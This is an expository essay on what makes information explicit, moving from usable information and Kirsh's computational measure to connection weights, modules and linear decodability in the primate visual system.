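A and B are two independent fair bits, and Y = A XOR B, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the inputs are unknown, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Both inputs together determine Y, so the pair (A, B) carries 1 bit of Shannon information about Y.

Now suppose that the reader can only compute a weighted sum s = w₁A + w₂B + c and turn it into a probability for Y = 1 by the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For a given input, the log-loss is log₂(1 + e^(−m)), where m is s if Y is 1 and −s if Y is 0. The four equally likely inputs give these values of m:

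| A | B | Y | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −w₁ − w₂ − c |

The four values add up to zero for any weights, so their average is zero. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the average loss is at least the loss at the average, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. The reader can reach 1 bit by setting every weight to zero, which makes it ignore the input. So H_V(Y|X) = 1, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

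Suppose the reader then receives the product AB as a third input. Since Y = A + B − 2AB, the reader can compute s = 10(A + B − 2AB − ½), which is 5 when Y is 1 and −5 when Y is 0. The loss falls to about 0.01 bits, and larger multipliers bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is now 1 bit. The Shannon information is unchanged because A and B already determined their product.

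The zero depends on how the reader turns a sum into a probability. A reader who applies a cut-off to A + B − ½ gets three of the four cases right and fails only when both bits are 1. If the reader assigns a probability of 3/4 to each answer it gives, the average loss is 0.81 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits of usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version of the measure for single cases, which shows where the 0.19 comes from. Compared with ignoring the input, using it lowers the loss by about 0.58 bits in each of the three correct cases and raises it by 1 bit in the fourth. "Linearly readable" is therefore ambiguous until somebody specifies the whole reader, including the scoring, because a 75 percent hit rate and 0 usable bits can both describe the same inputs.

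The XOR case can also be read as encryption, where Y is a one-bit message, B is a random key and A = Y XOR B is the ciphertext. A alone carries no Shannon information about Y, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power would still have to guess. The key supplies the missing information here, but in RSA it only reduces the computation needed to recover the message, so only the RSA case is about explicitness.

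*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that, in general, a representation that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form may have high Shannon information but low usable information. Whether adding the product "creates" information is partly a question of wording. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, since a computed feature only makes existing information more usable. The second wording is safer because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and remains true.

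### How usable information relates to Kirsh's measure

In Kirsh's terms, X is the vehicle, Y is the content, and V stands for the system. Kirsh asks how much computation the system needs to extract a given content, whereas Xu and colleagues ask how much of the content a given computation yields. A series of progressively larger classes of readers connects the two approaches. For XOR, weighted sums of A and B yield 0 bits, and allowing their product as well yields 1 bit. The first class that yields enough of the content gives a degree of explicitness, where "enough" corresponds to the stated level of accuracy that k requires.

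The choice of series can greatly change the result. Suppose we ask whether a string of six random bits contains an odd number of 1s. One series allows weighted sums of single bits, then products of two bits, then of three, and so on. By the same argument as for XOR, the usable information stays at 0 through products of five and jumps to 1 bit at six, so the answer is as implicit as it could be on this scale. But a reader who goes through the string from left to right, flipping a switch at each 1, needs only six simple steps. Neither series is correct in general, so a researcher has to choose one that matches what the system can do.

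A larger class doesn't always find more usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that both entropies fall or stay the same as V grows, but the difference between them can shrink. Suppose a statement is true 90 percent of the time, a signal reveals whether it is true, and the reader can assign only the probabilities 0, ½ and 1. Without the signal, the reader does best by always assigning ½, which gives a loss of 1 bit. With the signal the loss is 0, so the usable information is 1 bit. A reader who can also assign 0.9 has a loss of about 0.47 bits without the signal and 0 with it, so the usable information is only 0.47 bits. Researchers who compare classes by explicitness should therefore check that all of them can reach the same baseline.

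H_V also differs from Kirsh's criterion because it uses the best function in V, whether or not the reader has found it. If V contains every function that a computer can run within a second, it includes the function that decrypts messages with a particular private key. Under the formula, an eavesdropper with this V could read everything sent under that key. Kirsh's C is an actual system, so an eavesdropper who lacks the key isn't assumed to have the decryption function. The difficulty of finding the function also matters when fitting probes to language models.

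### Recent work on observers with limited computing power

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, count the length of the reader's program as well as its errors. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimises

length of P in bits + average log-loss of P on the data

The length of the winning program is the data's *epiplexity*, a measure of the structure an observer with that time limit can extract. The remaining loss is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, a measure of what looks random to that observer.

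Pseudorandom number generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string, show how far this differs from Shannon entropy. If a generator stretches 256 random bits into a million, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole output. Finzi and colleagues consider an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. They prove that for this observer, the output of a secure generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy, here close to a million bits, and almost no epiplexity. The theorem describes how these quantities grow with the length of the seed, and it assumes that secure generators exist, which is widely believed but unproved.

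Epiplexity measures the structure in a whole body of data without reference to any question about it. The conditional version is closer to Kirsh's concern. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) restates it as the length of the best time-limited program for predicting Y from X. The keypad lock with a memory slot for every code needs one lookup, and a reader of binary needs one look to tell whether a number is odd, so the two readings are equally explicit if we count only steps. They differ in program length, because the lock's program has to contain the whole list of permitted codes, while the program for oddness is a single short rule.

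In practice, researchers can only estimate these quantities. Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data and derive the program length from how the loss falls during training. The simpler of their two methods rests on a heuristic argument. Training a network on epiplexity directly would require an estimate that updates throughout training and takes little compute, and *Compositional Objectives* notes that neither method naturally provides one. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) groups epiplexity with usable information and older measures of program length under time limits, because they all distinguish what is in the data from what a limited observer can extract. None of these measures specifies which limits to set for a given brain or network.

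### Consequences of what a system already stores

Finzi and colleagues count mathematics among the activities that classical information theory describes badly, because mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information. The same problem arises for anyone with beliefs. A person who understands multiplication has everything she needs to determine whether 8,633 is prime. If she divides by each prime in turn, she finds on the twenty-fourth attempt that 8,633 = 89 × 97, which raises the question of whether she already knew this.

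Someone can know the axioms of geometry without knowing every theorem, yet people do know some consequences they have never derived, such as that 8,634 is even. On Kirsh's measure, a fact that takes a glance to work out and one that takes 24 divisions, as testing a number of this size for primality can, are both implicit. The work can grow very quickly. Checking by brute force whether a conclusion follows from premises about 30 yes-or-no facts means going through about a billion combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. A claim that someone knows a consequence is therefore incomplete unless it indicates how long she has to work it out. Two examiners may reasonably disagree about what a candidate knows if one allows a minute and the other allows an afternoon.

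Kirsh found it odd to call underived consequences implicit knowledge, because other kinds of implicit knowledge never become explicit, however long people reflect. His example is grammar. On Chomsky's view, the rules of a native speaker's language shape every sentence she says, yet she may be unable to state them even after years of thought. By contrast, she can find the factors of 8,633 in a few minutes, but they have no effect on what she says or does until she finds them.

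## Connection weights and isolated modules: cases brought against Kirsh

A neural network's connection weights store what it has learned, much as a speaker's brain must store her grammar in some form. Weights are a hard test for Kirsh's criterion because a network can retrieve a fact from them quickly even though none of its parts stores only that fact.

### Two facts in the same two weights

Suppose a small network outputs the number of the floor a person works on. Its two input units receive a code for the person's name, and its one output unit adds up the weighted inputs. Anna, whose code is (1, 1), works on floor 5, and Ben, whose code is (1, −1), works on floor 1. Weights of 3 and 2 store both facts, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1.

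Each weight affects both Anna's floor and Ben's. Raising the first from 3 to 4 changes the network's output to floor 6 for Anna and floor 2 for Ben. If Anna moves to floor 7 and Ben stays where he is, both weights have to change, to 4 and 3. On a typed list, someone could correct Anna's line without changing Ben's. Steiner calls the network's method superpositional storage, meaning that the same physical parts carry several contents at once.

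On the symbol view, the network does not explicitly represent Anna's floor, because no distinct unit encodes it. Kirsh's 1990 conditions lead to the same conclusion, because they require vehicles that are easy to separate, and here two facts share one vehicle. But his later formula depends only on how much computation the network needs. Here it needs only a single weighted sum, so by that formula the weights encode Anna's floor quite explicitly. Steiner reports that Clark and the philosopher Hugh Clapin accept this result for knowledge stored in weights.

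But the weights are explicit for only one kind of question. Finding who works on floor 5 requires trying one name after another until the network outputs 5, which could take a thousand attempts in a large firm. The network would need an extra part to determine whether Anna works above Ben, because it would have to hold one answer while computing the other. This weakness falls under Clark's second dimension, variety of use, since the network can use the weights easily but in only one way.

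Kirsh's k(R, I, C) can express the same point if we calculate it for many contents and many readers. Variety of use is then roughly the number of combinations of content and reader for which k is low. So Clark's proposal in *The Presence of a Symbol* is compatible with Kirsh's formula, and it is a good reason not to rely on a single value of k. *Explicitness*, a more recent essay by the pseudonymous writer tsvibt (2023), similarly ties explicitness to how readily a mind can combine one item with its others. For example, someone may be able to define every term in a mathematical expression and still be unable to conclude anything from it.

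Psychologists have found the same narrowness in people. In experiments by Arthur Reber, people learned from feedback to sort strings of letters, such as "aaba" and "bba", by whether they followed a hidden set of rules. Researchers credited people with implicit knowledge if they sorted new strings consistently but could not report a rule. What they had learned was available for sorting but apparently not for speech. David Shanks and Mark St. John objected in 1994 that researchers using such tests may ask about the wrong content. A person may be sorting by familiar fragments, such as common pairs of letters, and may be able to report those if asked. In that case, her failure to state the rules is no evidence about the information she uses.

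### Which eye saw the flash

A *module* is a specialised part of the mind that passes its results, but not its intermediate states, to other parts. Early vision is the standard example. Many cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond mainly to one eye, so their activity carries information about which eye received a stimulus. Later stages of vision use this information to work out depth, so swapping the two pictures in a stereoscope makes near things look far away and far things look near. Yet people who see a brief flash with one eye usually can't tell which eye it was when they have no other clues.

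Steiner argues that the process view wrongly excludes states inside isolated modules. These states are physically present, have their own format and have effects, but the rest of the system cannot access them, so they are not explicit if explicitness means ease of access for the system. The symbol view does not exclude them, since a symbol inside a module is still a symbol.

A defender of Kirsh can reply that the information about which eye is active is explicit for the module that computes depth but not for the rest of the brain. The module's cells can extract it with very little computation. The parts of the brain that produce speech cannot extract it with any amount of computation, because it never reaches them.

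Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, had already made this kind of distinction for computer programs. Suppose a chess program running on an ordinary computer contains the instruction to bring the queen out early. The instruction is in a file, and the interpreter, a separate program that carries out the instructions, reads it. Cummins concludes that the file represents the instruction to the interpreter but not to the chess player, which merely executes it. If engineers built the same program directly into circuits, nothing would represent the instruction.

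Steiner concedes that a content may need a user and denies only that the user must be the whole system. His objection therefore counts against Kirsh only if C always stands for the whole creature, which Kirsh's formula doesn't require.

Explicitness relative to a reader is easy to achieve if any part of a system may serve as the reader. Nearly every state that affects anything has an immediate neighbour that responds to it in one step, so almost every active state explicitly encodes something for some reader. A light receptor in the eye, for example, passes a signal to the next cell, so the brightness at one point of the image is explicit for that cell. A researcher who claims that a brain or a network encodes a content explicitly therefore has to say why the chosen reader matters.

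The formula also does not distinguish information that is hard to decode from information that is out of reach. A visitor cannot read a plainly written letter in a locked drawer or a letter in cipher on the desk, but unlocking the drawer solves only the first problem. Kirsh recognises both obstacles when he discusses why people cannot state some of what they know. The knowledge may be in a part of the brain with no direct connection to language, or it may take too much processing to put into words.

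He describes patients with *blindsight*, who have lost part or all of their visual field through brain damage. They insist that they see nothing, yet they can often tell, though not very reliably, whether a stimulus is present. Kirsh suggests that the information arrives either in the wrong form or in the wrong place. In both cases k for the patient's speech would be high or infinite, so a neurologist could not use it to decide which explanation is right.

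### A check that leaves no record

Modules and weights have states that carry the information, but Cummins describes a circuit fault-finding program that has information without storing it. The program checks the capacitors only after it has verified that the power supply works. When it reaches the instruction "check the capacitors", it therefore has the information that the power supply works, though its memory need not contain any symbol that means "the power supply is OK". Cummins calls such information *control-implicit* and says that programmers rely on it constantly.

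Cummins also describes a program for repairing appliances that consists of unordered rules, each of which applies whenever its condition is met. Under one rule, if the appliance doesn't start, the program checks whether it is plugged in. This rule could go on applying forever, so Cummins adds that it should write "plug checked" into memory and apply only when that entry is missing. The program needs this record because it has no fixed order of steps to guarantee that the plug has already been checked.

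On the symbol view, "plug checked" is explicit and the state of the power supply is not. Kirsh's formula gives a clear answer only for the plug, which any rule with access to the memory can look up in one step. The fault-finder never extracts the information about the power supply, because the programmer put the instruction about capacitors at a point where the power supply is sure to be working. One could say that the extraction takes no computation, which would make the information as explicit as possible, or that k is undefined because nobody has specified a reader that performs an extraction.

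If relying on information without computing it or looking it up counted as extracting it, every assumption built into a machine would be perfectly explicit. Marr suggested that the visual system can recover the three-dimensional shape of a moving object only if it assumes that objects are rigid. No part of the system computes or looks up this assumption. By that standard, rigidity would be the most explicit information in vision, which is absurd. Kirsh himself raises the possibility that such assumptions are only conditions under which the process succeeds. So it is better to say that information about the power supply is not explicit for any part of the fault-finder. An engineer with the program's listing can still infer that information at a glance from the instruction the program has reached.

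In another of Cummins's examples, much of the information lies outside the system. Directions to his house might consist of two lefts, a right and a parked blue car. Someone who also had directions to his friend Paul's house could not tell from the two lists whether Cummins and Paul live in the same place. She would have to follow both routes or trace them on a map. The streets supply information that the directions do not contain, even in a less convenient form. Before we ask how much work it takes to extract a content from a vehicle, we have to check that the vehicle is enough to determine that content.

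### Definitions that keep a structural requirement

Robert Hadley, a cognitive scientist, replied to Kirsh in 1995 that our ordinary use of "explicit" and "implicit" is not seriously confused or inconsistent. He proposed definitions that keep most of our firm intuitions about straightforward cases. He has a point about inconsistency. Kirsh showed that location, movability, definite meaning and availability need not occur together, but neither do the features of a ripe fruit. People may hesitate to call a sweet but green pear "ripe" without contradicting themselves. Many people would also say, without contradiction, that "Police police police police police" states its content explicitly and is hard to understand.

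Hadley also wanted the distinction to preserve the dispute over whether the mind stores its rules as symbols or in connections. The floor network illustrates his worry. If quick retrieval is enough, a pair of weights can be as explicit as a typed list, and the two sides can no longer be distinguished by whether they treat knowledge as explicit. They could still ask whether the rules have separate vehicles. A defender of Kirsh would say that this was always the real question and that "explicit" was a misleading name for it.

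*Explicitness with psychological ground* keeps a structural requirement while allowing degrees of explicitness. The paper defends its three conditions with psychological studies, including Shanks and St. John's, and then applies the conditions to explicit rules in neural networks. This account avoids calling a content explicit merely because some process can access it quickly. Its answer for the floor network still depends on what counts as the right structure.

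Steiner holds that a system S explicitly represents a content p at time t if and only if some distinct physical structure occurs in S at t and its occurrence has the function of carrying p. The structure needs neither syntax nor a fixed location, and it may share parts with other structures. If three contents use units 1 and 2, units 2 and 3, and units 1 and 3, every unit serves two contents, but each content still has its own set of units. Steiner excludes only total overlap, where exactly the same parts carry two contents at the same time. He therefore denies that weights explicitly represent what they store, although he insists that they affect what the system does.

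The table compares the three accounts. Steiner does not discuss the program or the memory entry, so the entries under his name for those two cases come from applying his definition.

| Information and vehicle | Symbol view | Kirsh's later formula | Steiner's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's floor, in the weights | Not explicit | Explicit for the network | Not explicit |
| Which eye saw the flash, in early vision | Explicit if the cells' states are symbols | Explicit for the cells that compute depth, not for speech | Explicit |
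| The power supply works, in the program's position | Not explicit | Not explicit if nothing extracts it | Probably not explicit |
| "Plug checked", in memory | Explicit | Explicit for rules that look it up | Explicit |

Steiner's rule about overlap can exclude information that is easy to read from an ordinary network layer. The heating controller's two middle units have activations h₁ and h₂. One later unit could compute 3h₁ + 4h₂ to detect whether somebody is home, while another computes 4h₁ − 3h₂ to measure how cold it is outside. Each content takes one weighted sum to read, and either sum can change while the other stays the same. But the same two units carry both contents, so on a strict reading of the rule neither is explicit.

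Steiner might reply that the two totals go to different places, since he allows vehicles to be distinguished partly by where they project. That would rescue the example, but then we could not count the vehicles without looking at what reads them, and his account would be much closer to the process view he rejects.

### Accessible now and accessed now

Steiner's more general complaint is that the process view confuses representation with access. He thinks a theory of explicit representation should describe what is physically present in a system, whereas ease of access describes what the system can do. Kirsh's measure can change without any change in the vehicle, as when an accountant loses her calculator. A defender can accept this and reply that a relational property is still a legitimate one, just as whether a key fits depends partly on the lock. The disagreement is partly about which property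 should be called "explicit".

Steiner's objection about time is harder to answer. Before anyone asks where Anna works, the network holds the fact only in its weights. When someone enters her name, the output unit takes the value 5. Steiner says the process view classifies both states as explicit and so fails to distinguish content the system could access now from content it is accessing now. He considers this difference basic because only active states take part in what the brain is doing at a given moment.

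Degrees of explicitness don't restore the distinction. In this example the active state is more explicit, because reading the 5 takes less computation than recomputing it from the weights. But the order can easily reverse. If a system is working on the number 8,633, its active state determines the factor 89, but finding that factor takes 24 divisions. Anna's floor is dormant in the weights, yet computing it takes one weighted sum, so the dormant fact is more explicit as measured by k.

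Naming the reader doesn't help here either, since the reader is the same before and after the question. The defender has to add a separate claim about whether the reader is extracting the information at that time. This is reasonable, but in adding it the defender concedes that a low k describes only what a system could do.

Steiner's definition does not fully capture the difference between accessible and accessed either. It requires an active structure with the function of carrying the content, but a structure can be active without anything reading it. Suppose the output unit is at 5 but the display that normally shows its value is switched off. By Steiner's definition, the network explicitly represents Anna's floor, although nothing is accessing it. The output unit would be in the same state with the display on, so finding out whether anything reads the 5 would require intervening on the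 unit.

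## Object identity in the visual system: where explicit came to mean linearly decodable

Whether information is explicit depends on what reads it. Neuroscientists who study vision have settled on one kind of reader, a single neuron that adds up weighted signals from other neurons, and they call information explicit if such a neuron could extract it. The definition comes from research on how the brain recognises objects. Nearly all the information needed to do this is present at the start of visual processing, but in a form that is very hard to read.

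### Two objects on a retina with four receptors

In a human eye, about 100 million receptors respond to light, and about a million ganglion cells carry the result to the brain. The signals then pass through the ventral visual stream, a series of cortical areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Macaque monkeys have a similar stream, and much of the single-cell evidence comes from them.

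The retinal ganglion cells' signals are usually enough to determine which object somebody is looking at. When two objects cast the same image, for example because most of each is hidden, the viewer has to rely on prior assumptions. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, argue that everyday recognition is typically hard because of the format of the information, not a lack of it. A face produces a different pattern of activity whenever it turns, moves or comes closer. The brain has to treat all these patterns as the same face and still distinguish them from the patterns other faces produce.

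DiCarlo and Cox describe each pattern of neural activity as a point in a space with one axis for every cell. As a face turns, its point moves over a curved surface called the face's *object manifold*. In the retina, the surfaces of two faces bend around each other like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The sheets never cross, so a point's exact position determines whose face it is, but no flat cut through the ball leaves one sheet on each side. A linear decoder, which is neuroscientists' term for a linear probe of brain activity, applies a cut-off to a weighted sum. This always makes a flat cut, so the decoder can't separate the two faces.

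The same problem arises in a toy retina with four receptors, at the top, right, bottom and left of a circle. Each receptor has activity 1 when lit and 0 otherwise. A wedge lights two neighbouring receptors, and a bar lights two opposite ones. Both objects can rotate.

| Object | Possible images (top, right, bottom, left) |
|---|---|
| Wedge | (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1) |
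| Bar | (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) |

All six images are different, so the image always determines the object. But the average of the four wedges is (½, ½, ½, ½), and so is the average of the two bars. If a weighted sum put every wedge above some cut-off and every bar below it, the two averages would also fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. They are the same point, so no such weighted sum exists.

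Suppose a second layer has six units, one for each pair of receptors. Each unit adds the values of its two receptors, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative total with zero, so it is active only if both receptors are lit. Every image then activates exactly one unit. A later neuron that adds the values of the four units for neighbouring pairs gets 1 for any wedge and 0 for any bar. The second layer contains no information that the receptors lacked, but a single weighted sum of its units now gives the object's identity.

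Real vision can't have a separate unit for every possible image. DiCarlo and Cox propose that each area flattens the surfaces a little, working only on its own inputs, and that the small changes add up. V1 has about a hundred times as many neurons as the retina has ganglion cells, which gives the surfaces more room to spread out and may help flatten them. DiCarlo and Cox wrote in 2007 that nobody yet knew how the ventral stream performs the whole transformation.

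### Identity, position, size and pose in IT

There was already evidence that IT has the better format. DiCarlo and Cox report an experiment in which linear decoders determined an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 IT neurons, despite changes in the object's position and size. The same kind of decoder failed on 200 simulated V1 neurons, although this comparison depends on how accurate the simulation was. More powerful, nonlinear decoders did not do substantially better on the IT neurons, which suggests that the linear decoders missed little of the category information there.

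DiCarlo and Cox argued that a population of IT cells can separate objects without losing everything else about the image. That other information would be lost if every cell matched the textbook ideal, responding to one object regardless of its position or orientation. A population can instead flatten each object's surface without shrinking it to a point, as the six units of the toy retina do. Summing the top-right and bottom-right units shows whether a wedge is on the right, and replacing the four wedge units with a single "wedge" unit would discard that information.

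Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) studied these other properties directly in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*. A property is "category-orthogonal" if it varies independently of category. For example, a car or a chair can be on the left or the right, near or far, and facing any direction. They recorded from about 300 sites in macaque V4 and IT, using 5,760 images of 64 objects that varied in position, size and pose on cluttered backgrounds.

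Linearly decodable information about all three properties, and about others such as an object's perimeter and aspect ratio, increased along the ventral stream. It reached human levels in IT. IT activity also predicted the pattern of human performance across properties better than activity in earlier areas did. A hierarchical neural network model produced the same differences between areas.

The result for position is the most surprising. V1 seems ideal for locating things, since each of its cells responds to a small part of the visual field. A likely explanation is that a V1 cell responds to an edge at its location whether the edge belongs to a chair or to the wallpaper behind it. Finding the chair's position requires separating the chair from its background, which is a large part of recognising it.

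Hong and colleagues describe the increase by calling the information "more explicit", so they too treat explicitness as a matter of degree. But their scale is closer to usable information than to Kirsh's measure, because it fixes the computation and compares how much information that computation yields. A decoder's accuracy also depends on how noisy the recordings are and how many cells they include, so a difference in accuracy between two areas reflects their formats only if the recordings are comparable in both respects.

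### Why one weighted sum counts as cheap

A neuron, like a unit in an artificial network, adds up weighted signals and fires if the total is high enough. So if a linear decoder can extract a property from a population of cells, a neuron with the same weights could extract it in one step. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, add that the neuron must receive input from enough of the activity pattern.

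In *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) write that the ventral stream cannot create information about an object's identity but makes it more explicit, meaning more available to a simple weighted sum. A year later, Kriegeskorte and Kievit stated as a definition that a property is explicitly represented if it can be read out with a linear combination of the neurons' activities.

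*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) quotes that definition and connects the idea behind it to Kirsh's 1990 chapter, since both make explicitness relative to a procedure for reading the information. In Kirsh's formula k(R, I, C), R is the pattern of activity in an area, I is the object's identity and C is one neuron further along. The definition specifies the reader and the unit of computation (one neuronal step), both of which Kirsh left open. Researchers can then measure explicitness by fitting a decoder.

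The definition also loses part of Kirsh's scale, because it covers only the first step. The retina and V1 both fail the test for object identity, although V1 has fewer steps left. We could restore the scale by counting the remaining stages. Reading an object's identity takes at least four steps from V1 (through V2, V4 and IT, then to a neuron that reads it out), but only one from IT. DiCarlo and Cox estimate that each cortical stage takes about 20 milliseconds.

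If C were the whole visual system, even the retina would encode objects fairly explicitly, since a person recognises most things within a fraction of a second. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that the average person's brain certainly contains the specialised decoder that retinal signals require, so one could say that the retina represents object identity for that person. Choosing a single neuron as the reader rules out this conclusion. The choice is reasonable for comparing areas, because if the reader could do everything the ventral stream does, object identity would be almost as explicit at the start of the stream as at its end.

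A decoder can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Suppose a researcher fits one to the toy retina using only two images, a wedge at the top right and an upright bar. The decoder can subtract the bottom receptor's value from the right one's, which gives 1 for the wedge and −1 for the bar. It will succeed on any number of new recordings of these two images, although it reads the receptors directly. For a wedge at the bottom left, the subtraction also gives −1, so the decoder misclassifies it as a bar.

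Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore say that researchers must fit a decoder to some cats and dogs and test it on others. Adding images doesn't help if the decoder is tested on the same images it was fitted to, since a weighted sum over enough cells can fit almost any labels. If the test includes no new cats and dogs, accurate decoding shows only that the images produce different patterns of activity, which is already true in the retina.

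### What a single neuron can compute and what it receives

Baker and colleagues object that linear decodability may be too strict a test of whether a format is usable, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions. A neuron that multiplied the top receptor's response by the bottom one's, multiplied the right by the left, and added the two products would output 1 for any bar and 0 for any wedge. For that neuron, the object's identity would already be explicit in the toy retina, and the second layer would be unnecessary. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also hold that a single neuron can perform some simple nonlinear operations.

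The definition may also be too loose, because the brain's wiring is sparse. A decoder can use every recorded cell, but a neuron receives signals from only a small fraction of the cells in an area. Suppose one cell's activity is c, which indicates whether the animal in view is a cat, and another's is l, the brightness of the light. In a second area, one cell's activity is c + l and the other's is c − l. A decoder with access to both cells can recover c equally well in either area, since half the sum of c + l and c − l is c, so the definition counts c as equally explicit in both. But a neuron connected to only one cell could recover c in the first area and not in the second.

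Noise can widen the gap between what a decoder can read out and what a neuron can. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder that gives a large negative weight to a signal carrying no information about the stimulus. This signal shares its noise with an informative one, so subtracting it removes noise from the informative one. A neuron that receives no input from the uninformative signal would do worse than the decoder.

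Researchers usually record only a few hundred cells, though, while a neuron may receive signals from thousands, most of them unrecorded, so a decoder may fail at a task in which a neuron would succeed.

Both objections concern the choice of reader and do not challenge Kirsh's criterion. k is lower than linear decoding suggests if neurons can multiply, and higher if they lack the right connections. To determine k, neuroscientists would need a description of the neurons that actually receive the signals.

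In some parts of the brain, a weighted sum plausibly describes how downstream neurons read the activity. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, give the example of fast reaching movements, which ultimately depend on how activity in the motor system projects onto the neurons that drive the muscles. They find linear readout less convincing for the areas between sensation and movement that support flexible thinking. An experimenter may be able to decode a variable linearly from these areas, they write, but there is no a priori reason to assume that the brain relies on a linear decoder.

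### The decoder's dictum

The claim so far is that a neuron could read the information. Many neuroscientists go further and hold that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Ritchie and colleagues call this principle the *decoder's dictum* and argue that it is false. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. In this report's terms, the dictum treats decodability as strong evidence of use.

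Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning for treating linearly decodable information as available to the brain. The brain must decode its own signals, and a linear decoder resembles the way neurons do this, so whatever the decoder extracts is probably available to the brain too. Researchers who reason this way generally distrust nonlinear decoders, because a powerful one could extract information that the brain cannot use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are also "informationally greedy", because they use any difference between the experimental conditions that improves their score, whether or not the brain uses it.

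Most of their evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In V1, cells that respond to edges at a particular angle lie together in columns. A typical voxel is too coarse to resolve these columns, yet linear decoders can use V1 voxels to determine the angle of the stripes a person is looking at. There are at least three competing explanations. Voxels may by chance sample some columns more than others, V1's map of the visual field may favour certain angles in certain places, or the decoder may be using activity caused by the outer edges of the striped patch. So even for a property that V1 is known to represent, researchers don't know which signal the decoder uses.

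Decoding accuracy is also a poor guide to which area is specialised for a feature. Seymour and colleagues decoded visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 but only 65 percent from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Nor does a failure to decode information show that it is absent. In macaques, Dubois and colleagues could not decode face identity from functional MRI of areas whose individual cells represent it strongly.

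These results are a serious problem for decoding from brain scans. No neuron receives voxels as input, so the argument about a downstream neuron never applied directly to them. Ritchie and colleagues go further and say decoding cannot show that the brain could even use the information. That seems too strong for recordings from individual cells. If a decoder trained on these recordings generalises to new images, a neuron with suitable connections could read the information in one step, though it is unknown whether any neuron has those connections.

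*Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* describes recordings from individual cells in the human lateral occipital complex, a region that probably corresponds to part of monkey IT. The images separated an object's shape from its category, and the cells responded mainly to shape. Linear decoders could still classify category reliably, even in data sets that were entirely shape-based. If those decoders also work on new objects, category is explicit by the neuroscientists' definition even though the cells are not tuned to it. This is awkward for the dictum, because someone who saw only the decoding scores might conclude that the region represents category.

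Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use apples to show how such mistakes arise. If the ripe apples in an experiment are red and the unripe ones green, a brain response to colour will also predict ripeness. Experimenters can separate the two by including a variety that can stay green when ripe. The paper calls a response *sensitive* to a feature if it carries information about the feature, and *functional* if the brain uses it downstream. Even with perfectly chosen apples, decoding ripeness from a brain area shows only that the area's response is sensitive to ripeness. Activity might spill over into an area that plays no part in judging ripeness, and a decoder could still read ripeness from it.

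### From decoding to behaviour

One remedy is to check whether the decoded signal is related to what people do. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Williams and colleagues scanned people who were judging shapes. They could decode the shape's category from early visual areas equally well whether people answered correctly or not, but they could decode it from the lateral occipital complex only when people answered correctly. This suggests that the answers depended on the lateral occipital complex.

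Ritchie and colleagues consider such a correlation useful but insufficient. For example, V1 activity can predict whether a person sees a visual illusion because early processing influences the later processing that determines the answer. Information in a poor format may also correlate with behaviour if later areas reformat it before using it.

They propose using a psychological model to connect the arrangement of the activity patterns with behaviour. One such model comes from signal detection theory, which describes an observer as comparing the evidence with a boundary. The further the evidence lies from the boundary, the faster the observer should respond. For a linear decoder, the distance is

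distance = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. With the weights (3, 4) and the constant −10 from the heating controller, ‖w‖ is 5. The evening's total of 8 puts its point 1.6 from the boundary, and the morning's total of −3 puts its point 0.6 away. If a person made the same judgement from the same activations, the evening should get the quicker answer.

Carlson, Ritchie and their co-workers tested this prediction in two studies of how people categorise objects, one using functional MRI and the other using magnetic recordings of brain activity. As predicted, people responded faster to objects whose activity patterns lay further from the decoder's boundary. Sha and colleagues instead asked people how alike various animals and inanimate objects were, then looked for brain areas whose activity patterns showed the same similarities. In the areas that matched best, the activity patterns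 placed the objects along a single continuum from less to more animate, rather than in two separate groups.

Predicting people's response times from distance to a decoder's boundary is a harder test than decoding alone, because a decoder can separate two categories perfectly even when distance and response time are unrelated. But a successful prediction is still a correlation. A clear photograph of a typical dog might produce activity far from the boundary in several brain areas and also a fast answer, even though the answer depends on only one of those areas. Ritchie and colleagues themselves say that the results don't suffice for conclusions about neural representation.

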